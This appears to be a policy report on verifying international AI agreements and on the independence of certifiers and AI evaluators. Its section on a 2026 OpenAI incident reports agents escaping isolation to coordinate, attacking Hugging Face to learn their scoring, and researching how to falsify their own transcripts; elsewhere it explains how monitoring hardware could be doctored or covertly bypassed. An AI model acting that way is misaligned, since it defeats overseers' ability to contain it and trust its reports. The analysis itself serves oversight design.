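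Inspectors can image simpler, older chip designs with a single layer and larger features, or engineers from both countries can make these chips together. These chips are too slow to train a large model but may be fast enough to record what goes in and out of a data center. Most proposals therefore put the trusted parts around the AI chips rather than inside them.

### Two data centers, one of them neutral

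Harack and colleagues want a state to be able to keep its computations secret and still prove, when it chooses, exactly what they were. They call this verifiable confidential computing.

1. Foreign inspectors examine the host state's data center, confirm what hardware it contains and how it connects to the outside, and leave cameras and other sensors behind.
2. The host trains or runs its models there. Equipment in the data center hashes the code and data and sends the other state only the hashes.
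3. The host later sends the data itself, encrypted, to a second data center in a neutral country. Both states have inspected this site and guard it together.
4. The other state supplies secret tests. Computers at the neutral site check that the data match the earlier hashes, run the tests and release only the results.
5. The neutral site deletes the data in a way that both states can verify.

The hashes in the second step could come from the AI chips' confidential computing features. These features already exist, but they depend on the chip maker's key. NVIDIA also did not design the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The hashes could instead come from network equipment placed between groups of chips, so that inspectors would not have to trust the chips. If a data center used both methods, a cheat would have to defeat two independent roots of trust.

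The sealed area could range from a single chip to a whole building. For armed forces that want to hide where their computers are, Harack and colleagues suggest a shipping container. Inspectors check and seal it, the owner moves it to a secret place, and its sensors keep reporting over the owner's network. The inspecting state could still try to locate the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting when the sensors registered the disturbance. Shielding and less precise timing would make this harder.

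The 2025 report's estimates of readiness assume a serious effort by governments.

| Task | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Build and install monitoring equipment outside the AI chips | Perhaps only several months |
| Cover a few key data centers in a crash program | About one year |
| Cover more computing power, more robustly | One to three years |
| Put new mechanisms inside AI chips | Several years before enough of the new chips are in use |
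| Verify detailed rules for AI weapons | Limited even after five years |

The neutral data center is the weakest part of the plan. It would hold both states' most sensitive data, and Harack and colleagues know of no public solution that would protect it from the most capable attackers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an approach that depends somewhat less on any one site. It uses six largely independent ways to check compliance, including features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. If each missed a given violation half the time, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But these methods also need significant research before they can be used.

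Governments can do that research before they have a treaty. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). American inspectors could tell which missile was leaving a Soviet factory because work on the necessary equipment had started years before anyone signed.

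### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed the network equipment in more detail. Their gateway sits on every line between a data center and the outside world and hashes whatever passes through. The hashes leave on an optical fiber, where a passive splitter, which has no processor to corrupt, divides the light into two beams. One beam goes to the inspectors, and the host reads the other to check that it contains the correct hashes and nothing else.

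The host might still smuggle information out in the parts of internet traffic that are normally random, such as the starting number of a connection, so the gateway overwrites these with new random numbers. Neither side may choose the new numbers alone, so the two sides generate them together. Usually, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side picked at random.

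Inspectors later select some of the hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The chance of catching a false record grows with the number of checks, as it does when Chrome audits certificates. With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching a host that falsified one record in a thousand, no matter how much traffic there was. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

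The gateway makes it hard to send the results of a secret computation out through the monitored lines, but it does not stop the computation from running inside the data center. Both sides would still need guards and cameras to stop someone from carrying the results out on a hard drive.

### One unit to use and another to take apart

If the inspectors supply the gateways and cameras, the host will worry about hidden transmitters, and if the host supplies them, the inspectors will worry about false readings.

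Arms-control engineers met this problem during the Cold War, when the United States wanted to place seismic sensors on Soviet soil to detect nuclear tests. The Soviet Union could forge the readings if they were unencrypted, but if they were encrypted, it could not tell what else the sensors were sending. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on a solution based on digital signatures, which let the host read every message but not alter it. He then showed that some signatures can hide a message, because the signer chooses a random number used in them. Joint coin flips address the same weakness in the gateway's traffic.

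Random selection deals with the hardware. One side supplies *N* identical units. The other picks one at random to install and *t* more to take apart. If the supplier has doctored *d* of the units, it succeeds only if the installed unit is doctored and all the dismantled ones are clean. The chance of that is

(*d* / *N*) × C(*N* − *d*, *t*) / C(*N* − 1, *t*)

If inspectors take apart one of ten units, the supplier's best strategy is to doctor five, which gives it a 28% chance of getting a doctored unit installed and a 50% chance of exposure. If they take apart four, its best strategy is to doctor two, which lowers its chance of success to 11% and raises the chance of exposure to about 67%. Both sides then seal and monitor the installed unit, since the host could otherwise tamper with it later.

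In a project that began in 2007, British and Norwegian scientists jointly built a box that measured radiation from a mock warhead. The box showed only a green or red light, so inspectors learned whether the object passed but not how it was made.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that testers sample mass-produced security chips, examining about one finished device in every thousand and imaging some of those in detail. The testers would have a 63% chance of picking at least one bad device if a state slipped in 1,000, but only a 1% chance if it slipped in ten. Sampling therefore works better against a state that needs thousands of altered chips to train a forbidden model than against one that needs a single chip to steal a model.

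For the second case, Aarne and Petrie propose a design that doesn't require the blocs to trust any one processor. Each bloc makes its own security processor to the same specification, every output passes through both, and the device locks if their results differ. A backdoor in one would be useless unless the other had the same backdoor. Both blocs would still have to trust the case around the processors, which might mean putting one bloc's case inside the other's.

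### Who signs the rules on a chip

The security processors belong to a larger proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A tamper-resistant processor next to each AI chip would either report what the chip had computed or enforce rules on it, for example by blocking the training of any model above a certain size that had not passed safety checks. David Dalrymple originally proposed that chips would enforce internationally agreed rules automatically and report to nobody. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) judges key parts of that idea likely infeasible at first, for technical and political reasons.

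Rules enforced on chips would be hard to abandon. A government that changed its mind could not rewrite the rules on chips already in use, and if it began making unrestricted chips, other states would have time to react. But whoever signs changes to the processor's firmware controls the rules. Aarne and Petrie start from three provisions.

- Every approver, meaning a major state or bloc, must sign any new set of rules.
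- Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, and a device that has not received a new one locks itself.
- If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones.

Unanimity protects each state from rules aimed at its own industry, but it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how strict the rules are. Suppose each of five approvers independently supports a sensible new rule 90% of the time. All five will support it 59% of the time, while at least four will do so 92% of the time. Sensible rules would therefore pass much more quickly under a four-of-five rule, which threshold signatures could implement. But the United States or China would probably refuse to join a system in which the other four could outvote it. Harack and colleagues also warn that if every approver must sign each license to run the chips, an attacker can stop all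 the chips by physically destroying one approver's key.

The power to extend old rules keeps a single approver from shutting down the world's AI chips, but a group of approvers could abuse it by signing a strict new version of the rules in public and secretly extending the old one for their own data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers every signature, so that no approver could sign two conflicting versions.

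Slow approval does the most harm when an update repairs a security flaw, because an attacker may exploit the flaw within days. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design that would allow different kinds of update to require different signers, so a repair could need fewer signatures than a new rule. Rivals would still want to read the repair before installing it, because it could hide a change to the rules.

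A more serious objection is that one state might find a flaw that freed its own chips from the restrictions, then refuse to sign the fix while everyone else remained bound. Largely for this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement that only verifies compliance to be more stable than one that enforces rules on the chip. Under a verification-only agreement, a state that caught its rival cheating could stop complying the same day. This is a good argument for rivals to share control of the evidence but not of each other's chips.

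Either kind of agreement lasts only if neither state expects to gain by cheating. Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5 and losing it at 0, and that cheating first gives it a 75% chance of winning. Cheating is then worth 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, which is more than the 1 it gets by staying in the agreement. If the race also has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the value of cheating drops to about 1.01 minus a tenth of the harm, so even a moderate harm makes staying the better choice. At a 1% chance, the catastrophe would have to be more than eleven times as bad as the present balance is good. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a perceived risk of around 10% could also be enough to deter cheating. Whether the agreement lasts therefore depends largely on whether both governments believe the risk is that high.

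### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of sending foreign inspectors into AI companies. A country would pass if it had adopted the common standards in law and its regulator could enforce them. The standards might require licenses for training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and for data centers with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

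Certified countries would ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A country might also have to adopt these bans to keep its own certificate. Punishing a violator usually requires several governments to agree to act, but under this rule the punishment would continue unless they acted to stop it. Shipping and aviation have similar systems, and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

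A company's secrets would stay with its own national regulator. Small countries without a capable regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies. To keep powerful states involved, Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for those with the most advanced AI industries.

The proposal works less well between rivals. Washington would have to trust a Chinese regulator to be strict with Chinese companies, and Beijing would have to trust an American regulator in the same way. The proposal also leaves out military AI. Trade bans would be a weak threat against the two largest economies, and Trager and colleagues concede that if one key state left, others could follow in a chain. The proposal seems more useful for bringing third countries into an agreement that the United States and China had already reached and were checking by other means.

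### Two models for judging the evidence

Once the equipment has produced evidence, somebody has to decide whether a state has cheated. Nuclear arms control has two designs for this.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world, most of which already operate. They detect tremors, sounds in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles, and the stations sign their data so that the host country cannot alter it unnoticed. A center in Vienna sends the data and its own analysis to every member state, but the treaty leaves each state to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The treaty is not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but the network still detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. On-site inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force, and would then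 need 30 votes on a 51-member council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judges compliance more centrally. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites and report through the director general to a board of 35 states. The board can find a state in breach and refer it to the United Nations Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The agency relies on states' consent and cannot enforce anything alone, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that a similar agency for AI would face the same limits. Trager and colleagues also consider referral to the Security Council too political and too slow for AI. Referral would be useless against the United States or China, since both can veto the Council's resolutions.

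The test-ban design therefore suits these two rivals better, but they could not copy it exactly. Seismic readings reveal few secrets, whereas the records of a training run may include a company's methods or a military's plans. A joint system could send every member the hashes and test results but keep the data at the neutral site. States with strong AI expertise would write their own secret tests, and others could use a shared center's analysis, as smaller countries do with the test-ban center in Vienna.

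The IAEA is the better model for finding undeclared sites. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991, it began to consider intelligence from member governments. It limited access to a few staff, punished leaks and kept its own ability to check what it received. An AI agency would need something similar, because a gateway in a declared data center cannot detect a hidden data center.

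### Few suppliers and many outsiders

No country can yet make the most advanced AI chips on its own, according to Aarne and Petrie. A supplier's government could therefore disrupt an agreement by withholding chips or spare parts, or by demanding favors in exchange for them. Keeping the trusted equipment outside the AI chips reduces this danger, since many more factories can make simple gateways and sensors. However, inspectors who want to count the chips benefit from having only a few advanced factories to watch.

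Older chips and countries outside the agreement are harder to deal with. A member could claim to have lost thousands of chips in transit and run them secretly in a country that never signed. If each chip needed its license renewed regularly to operate, the other members could refuse renewal for the missing chips, but this would not work on older chips that lack a licensing mechanism.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the usual way to set a limit, which is to work out how much computing power a violation would take and verify everything above that amount. It covers only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial obstacles or sovereignty disputes that may decide whether outsiders join. The computing power a violation takes is also likely to fall. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given model each year, a violation that takes 10,000 chips today would take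 1,250 in three years. A hidden stock of 2,000 chips that seemed harmless when the states signed would then be more than enough.

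## Do certifiers bend to those who pay or appoint them?

Rival states have little reason to do each other favors. Most certifiers have more reason to favor the company they examine, because it chose them, pays them and can replace them next year.

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and has to decide whether to report it. Let *V* be the future fees it expects from the client, and *q* the chance that a failing report loses the client. If the auditor hides the fault, there is a chance *d* that somebody finds out. It would then lose *L*, chiefly the value of its license and reputation. Honesty pays only if

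*d* × *L* > *q* × *V*

If an auditor finds a fault at a client worth $4 million in future fees, and reporting it carries a 50% chance of losing the client, then reporting costs the auditor $2 million on average. If an auditor caught hiding the fault would lose a license worth $10 million, hiding it is more profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above 20%. Many auditors would report the fault anyway, but they will tend to lose clients to those who don't.

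A regulator that charges no fees can still bend to industry. It may depend on industry for recruits and for explanations of how the technology works, and so come to share industry's view of which risks matter. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of qualified AI evaluators who often share social networks and schools of thought with developers' employees.

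### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on payment comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required many of its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

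*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system over two years. The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to this kind of audit, with 233 randomly assigned to new rules and 240 left under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
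2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

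The engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old rules. For particles in smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% of them over it. The false readings clustered just under the limit. Auditors reported 73% of the plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Going by the net figures, auditors falsely reported about two-thirds of the readings over the limit as compliant under the old rules, and about one in seven under the new ones.

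In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm's work under one set of rules with its work under the other, so better auditors joining the new system would not explain it.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most. Those plants also risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator kept for large violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants. Accurate audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

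Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks. They have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but that evidence does not come from the random assignment. They also argue that the reforms depend on each other, and the inequality above shows why. Assignment reduces *q*, back-checks raise *d*, and better pay raises *L* by making the work more valuable to keep. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings. And if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business despite the back-checks.

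### Bond ratings, breast implants and the 737 MAX

Three well-known failures suggest how widely the Gujarat result might apply. They show different ways certifiers bend, but not how often it happens, since people remember these cases for having gone wrong.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade securities built from home loans. A bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

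The agencies said they had made an honest mistake because their models, like many others, had not allowed for a nationwide fall in house prices. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that honest error does not fully explain the ratings. One found that, within a single agency, the monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The other compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, a pattern that faulty models alone would not produce.

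The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to assess its quality system, which TÜV Rheinland approved. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the visits, and French government inspectors found the gel in 2010 after surgeons reported too many ruptures.

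In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless it had evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeals court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. The case does not by itself show that payment caused the failure, because a certifier on a public salary could have missed the same fraud if it had also announced its visits and not tested the product. But a certifier that competes for clients has little reason to do more than the rules require. EU law now requires surprise audits of medical device makers at least once every five years.

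At Boeing, the certifiers were the company's own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' engineers check designs on its behalf because it cannot hire enough specialists to check everything itself. By late 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down.

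In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. A House committee that investigated the 737 MAX crashes also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. The FAA took no fee from Boeing for its approval, so the regulator's dependence on the company seems to explain this. Deception also contributed. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the plane's flight-control software. Congress tightened the system in 2020 but kept delegation because it had no easy substitute for Boeing's engineers.

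### Auditors with an inspector behind them

Audits of company accounts are a test of whether inspection can keep auditors honest while clients still choose and pay them. The PCAOB, the American audit inspector, mainly measures the share of inspected audits in which the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

| Inspection year | Four largest firms | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
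| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | Reports still due in September 2026 |

The figures up to 2022 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*, and those for 2023 and 2024 come from the PCAOB. Firms outside the Big Four can do far worse. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report that inspectors faulted 86% of the BDO audits they examined in 2023 and 34% in 2025.

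These rates overstate how often audits are faulty, because the PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects by risk. A faulty audit also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, counted one corrected set of accounts among the 312 audits that the PCAOB inspected at the six largest firms for 2025. The rates also do not show why auditors fell short, which could be haste or inexperience as easily as a wish to please the client. They do show that licensed auditors who expect inspections still often sign without enough evidence.

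The fall to 8% is harder to interpret. Ernst & Young, whose own rate dropped from 28% to 5% in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may have changed instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints the PCAOB's board, has replaced all but one of its members since President Trump returned to office, and has cut its budget and staff. The post puts the odds that chance explains the improvement at 1 in 14,000, and notes that the PCAOB published no study of the causes, though it had published one the year before. It suggests that the board or the SEC struck out some of the inspectors' findings.

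The post describes its answer as speculative, and better audits may explain much of the drop. Outsiders cannot tell whether they do, because the law keeps draft findings secret. So a government that can appoint the people who inspect auditors may be able to get lenient audits without influencing any auditor directly.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

AI evaluators have faced a similar test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on the model hub Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the tasks. OpenAI then let in two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

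METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of its inquiry at OpenAI. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to have OpenAI's models read the agents' transcripts. OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered and could redact anything not already public. They agreed on seven questions, which excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. METR says it wanted to keep good relations with companies and not discourage them from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

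METR reported unfavorable findings, including agents that researched how to falsify their own transcripts. It estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some faked actions. When METR complained of gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied more data and extended the visit from two days to six.

Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as some of the attackers. The main problem was probably that METR depended on OpenAI for access, rather than for money. By METR's own account, donors promised it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and about half a percent of that would have covered the credits. But OpenAI also raised METR's usage limit tenfold, removed safety filters that would have blocked the analysis, and alone held the transcripts, and donations can't buy any of those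 things. In the inequality, *V* for METR is therefore future access rather than future fees.

### Who pays evaluators, and who lets them in

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it uses "significant free tokens". Apollo Research instead asks developers to pay a fair market price that never depends on the outcome, and it bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). Both evaluators still need developers to give them access.

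*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The point about authority seems stronger to me, because Anthropic could do the same to an evaluator with no friends in the industry.

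Evaluators' rights to publish have improved. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. By early 2026, METR's agreements with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave none of them a veto over its public report on the risks of their internal AI agents.

But each company could redact its own secrets, and could leave the project silently until it approved the release of its information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says it left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These may be ordinary editorial choices, but a regulator would want the comparisons. The option to leave silently is more worrying. All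 four companies stayed this time, but if one with bad results had left, readers would have seen only the better results.

Developers promised more after that. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

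In judging an evaluator's independence, its contract with the developer matters as much as public announcements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the two agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot shut out an evaluator who has found something alarming. It also warns against giving the developer too much control over the evaluator's notes. Outsiders can seldom check whether a contract follows these recommendations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation projects, had to judge independence from outward signs because the contract terms were not public.

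### Which root holders this evidence favors

The Gujarat result counts most against licensing if developers keep choosing their own auditors. Gujarat already had licenses, limits on repeat business and the threat of decertification, which is more than Illinois will require, and its auditors still hid most violations. The result is also the best evidence for combining licensing with assigned auditors and repeat checks, as the clearinghouse proposal does.

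The evidence on governments is mixed. They do not have to win clients, but the FAA came to depend on Boeing's engineers, and the SEC could replace most of the PCAOB's board within about a year. A government certifier therefore needs its own experts and some protection from whoever appoints it, though *Slaughter* makes that protection hard to provide. Chip makers are in a position closer to Boeing's, since NVIDIA checks its own products.

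The comparison of rating agencies suggests that those who rely on certificates should hold the trust anchors, since the agency that investors paid had less reason to inflate issuers' grades. But many investors before 2008 accepted the issuer-paid grades without question. Relying parties help only if they scrutinize certifiers, as browser makers do, and browser makers that also issue certificates have a conflict of interest.

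Splitting a key would not have helped in any of these cases, since nobody forged a signature. A public log would have preserved Gujarat's false readings, but anyone who plotted them could have seen the suspicious cluster just under the limit. The regulator did not plot them. Rival states have the strongest motive to look for each other's faults, but none of this evidence is about them, and each would still depend on the other for access.

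### A trial of assigned AI auditors

An experiment could test whether the Gujarat result holds for AI, and separately test the parts that Duflo and colleagues had to test together. It would need four groups of audits.

| | Auditor expects no repeat audit | Auditor knows a second team may repeat the audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Company chooses the auditor** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Trial assigns the auditor at random** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

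A central fund would pay every auditor the same fee, so that differences between the groups could not come from the fee. Every contract would also give auditors the same access, number of days and right to publish. Second teams would quietly repeat some audits in all four groups, as the engineers in Gujarat did, to count how often the first auditor had passed a company despite a serious fault. In groups 2 and 4, auditors whose work failed this comparison would lose pay.

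An auditor might also miss a fault through lack of skill. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work to test their ability. A company has no reason to hide a fault it knows is artificial, so these cases would measure skill without pressure from the company. Having the same firms work in several groups would also help.

The difficulty is finding enough audits. If the effect were as large as in Gujarat, where false passes fell from about 29% to 5%, the trial would need about 40 audits in each of its four groups, or 160 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting it. At one audit each per year, the six companies that signed the White House accord would take almost 27 years to supply them. Most of the cases would therefore have to come from companies that use AI for tasks such as hiring or lending, with frontier developers contributing several separate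 safety claims each. Claims from the same developer are not independent, so the trial would need somewhat more of them.

If groups 3 and 4 did much better than groups 1 and 2, legislators would have good reason to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. If only the expectation of a repeat audit mattered, a well-protected inspector like the PCAOB might be enough, and developers could keep choosing their auditors. If all four groups missed the same faults, the problem would be the auditors' skill or access, and assigning them through a clearinghouse would not fix it.

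## Can the holder use the power for other ends?

An auditor that takes nothing from developers and knows its subject well can still abuse its position. A state may use false certificates to spy. A certifier may shut out a rival or a whole country. An official may threaten a company's standing to win an unrelated argument. The requirements for a certificate may also gradually expand to cover matters far from its purpose.

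### Kazakhstan's root certificate

In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers in the capital to install a government root certificate on their phones and computers. A browser with that root would accept any certificate the government signed, including a false one for Facebook. The provider could then answer in Facebook's place, decrypt and read what the user sent, and pass it on to the real site without the user seeing a warning.

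The government said it wanted to protect citizens from fraud and hacking. Researchers at the University of Michigan's Censored Planet project and their colleagues found that the system intercepted connections to 37 domains, mainly social media and messaging services, on and off for 21 days. That looks more like surveillance than protection from fraud.

Mozilla had earlier refused Kazakhstan's request to add a national root to Firefox's store. The government bypassed the refusal by telling citizens to install the root themselves, since browsers normally accept roots that a device's owner has added. Browsers also don't require public log entries for such roots, so Certificate Transparency gave no protection. In August 2019, two weeks after the interception stopped, Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the root even on devices where the owner had installed it. The government tried again with a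 new root in December 2020, during what it called a cybersecurity exercise. The three companies and Microsoft blocked that one within two weeks.

A government could try something similar with AI hardware by ordering hospitals to accept a state verifier's key. The verifier could then report that a server was sealed while the state was reading the patient records on it.

### Article 45 and the browsers' right to refuse

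The European Union tried to settle by law which certificates browsers must accept. Its eIDAS regulation on electronic identity includes a website certificate that names the site's legal owner and is issued by companies that national authorities supervise. In 2021 the Commission proposed a revised Article 45 that would oblige browsers to recognize these certificates. Supporters wanted people to see who was behind a website. They could also fairly object that four American companies were deciding which European certificate issuers could do business.

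Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the text in November 2023. They objected that any member state could approve an authority able to certify any website in the world, and that browsers could not remove it or impose stricter rules without official agreement. In the earlier example of thirty authorities, adding one per member state would raise the chance of a false certificate from 26% to 44%.

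The worry had some precedent. In 2013 Google found false certificates for its own domains that traced back to the French government's cybersecurity agency. The agency said a government office had used them to inspect traffic on its own network, with the users' knowledge. Google then limited the agency's root in Chrome to French domains. The researchers feared that browser makers would lose the power to impose this kind of restriction.

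The final regulation took effect in May 2024. It still requires browsers to recognize the certificates and display the owner's identity, and it bars additional mandatory requirements for the certificates. A browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach may take precautions but must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the authority's status in place, it asks the browser maker to lift the precautions.

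However, the preamble says that browser makers remain free to secure websites and encrypt traffic as they think best. The technical standard makes this workable by letting a site use two certificates. An ordinary certificate, from an authority in the browser's root store, secures the connection, and the special one only identifies the site's owner. Browser makers favored this design because a bad identity certificate then cannot expose anyone's traffic.

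Google has continued to remove authorities, including Netlock, an officially qualified provider in Hungary. The researchers' concern would apply again if a court held that the articles override the preamble. This is possible because a preamble guides how EU law is read but is not binding by itself.

### Russian banks after the invasion

Certificates have been used to enforce sanctions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, DigiCert, Sectigo and other authorities stopped serving some Russian customers, and sanctioned banks lost certificates they were already using. An ordinary website certificate confirms only that its holder owns the web address, and nobody doubted that a bank such as VTB owned its address. The authorities were obeying the law, and many people would defend the sanctions, but the refusals had nothing to do with whether the certificates were accurate.

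In March 2022 Russia's digital ministry began offering free certificates under its own root. The major Western browsers did not accept the root, but Russia's Yandex Browser did. That September Sberbank, the country's largest bank, began moving its sites to the state certificates and told customers to install the root or switch to a Russian browser. Yandex Browser trusted the root only for a published list of sites. Installing the root directly on a computer set no such limit, and gave the Russian state the same technical ability that Kazakhstan had sought. Because the Western browsers did not accept the root, ordinary people had a practical reason to accept it themselves, though it could later be used for spying.

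Most Russian sites kept working because Let's Encrypt, already their largest supplier, went on issuing certificates to sites that were not under sanctions.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most important AI case so far concerns the US military's power to exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", which works like a certificate in reverse. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow it to use Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. It offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

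The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The Department made the designation formal on March 3, under two laws.

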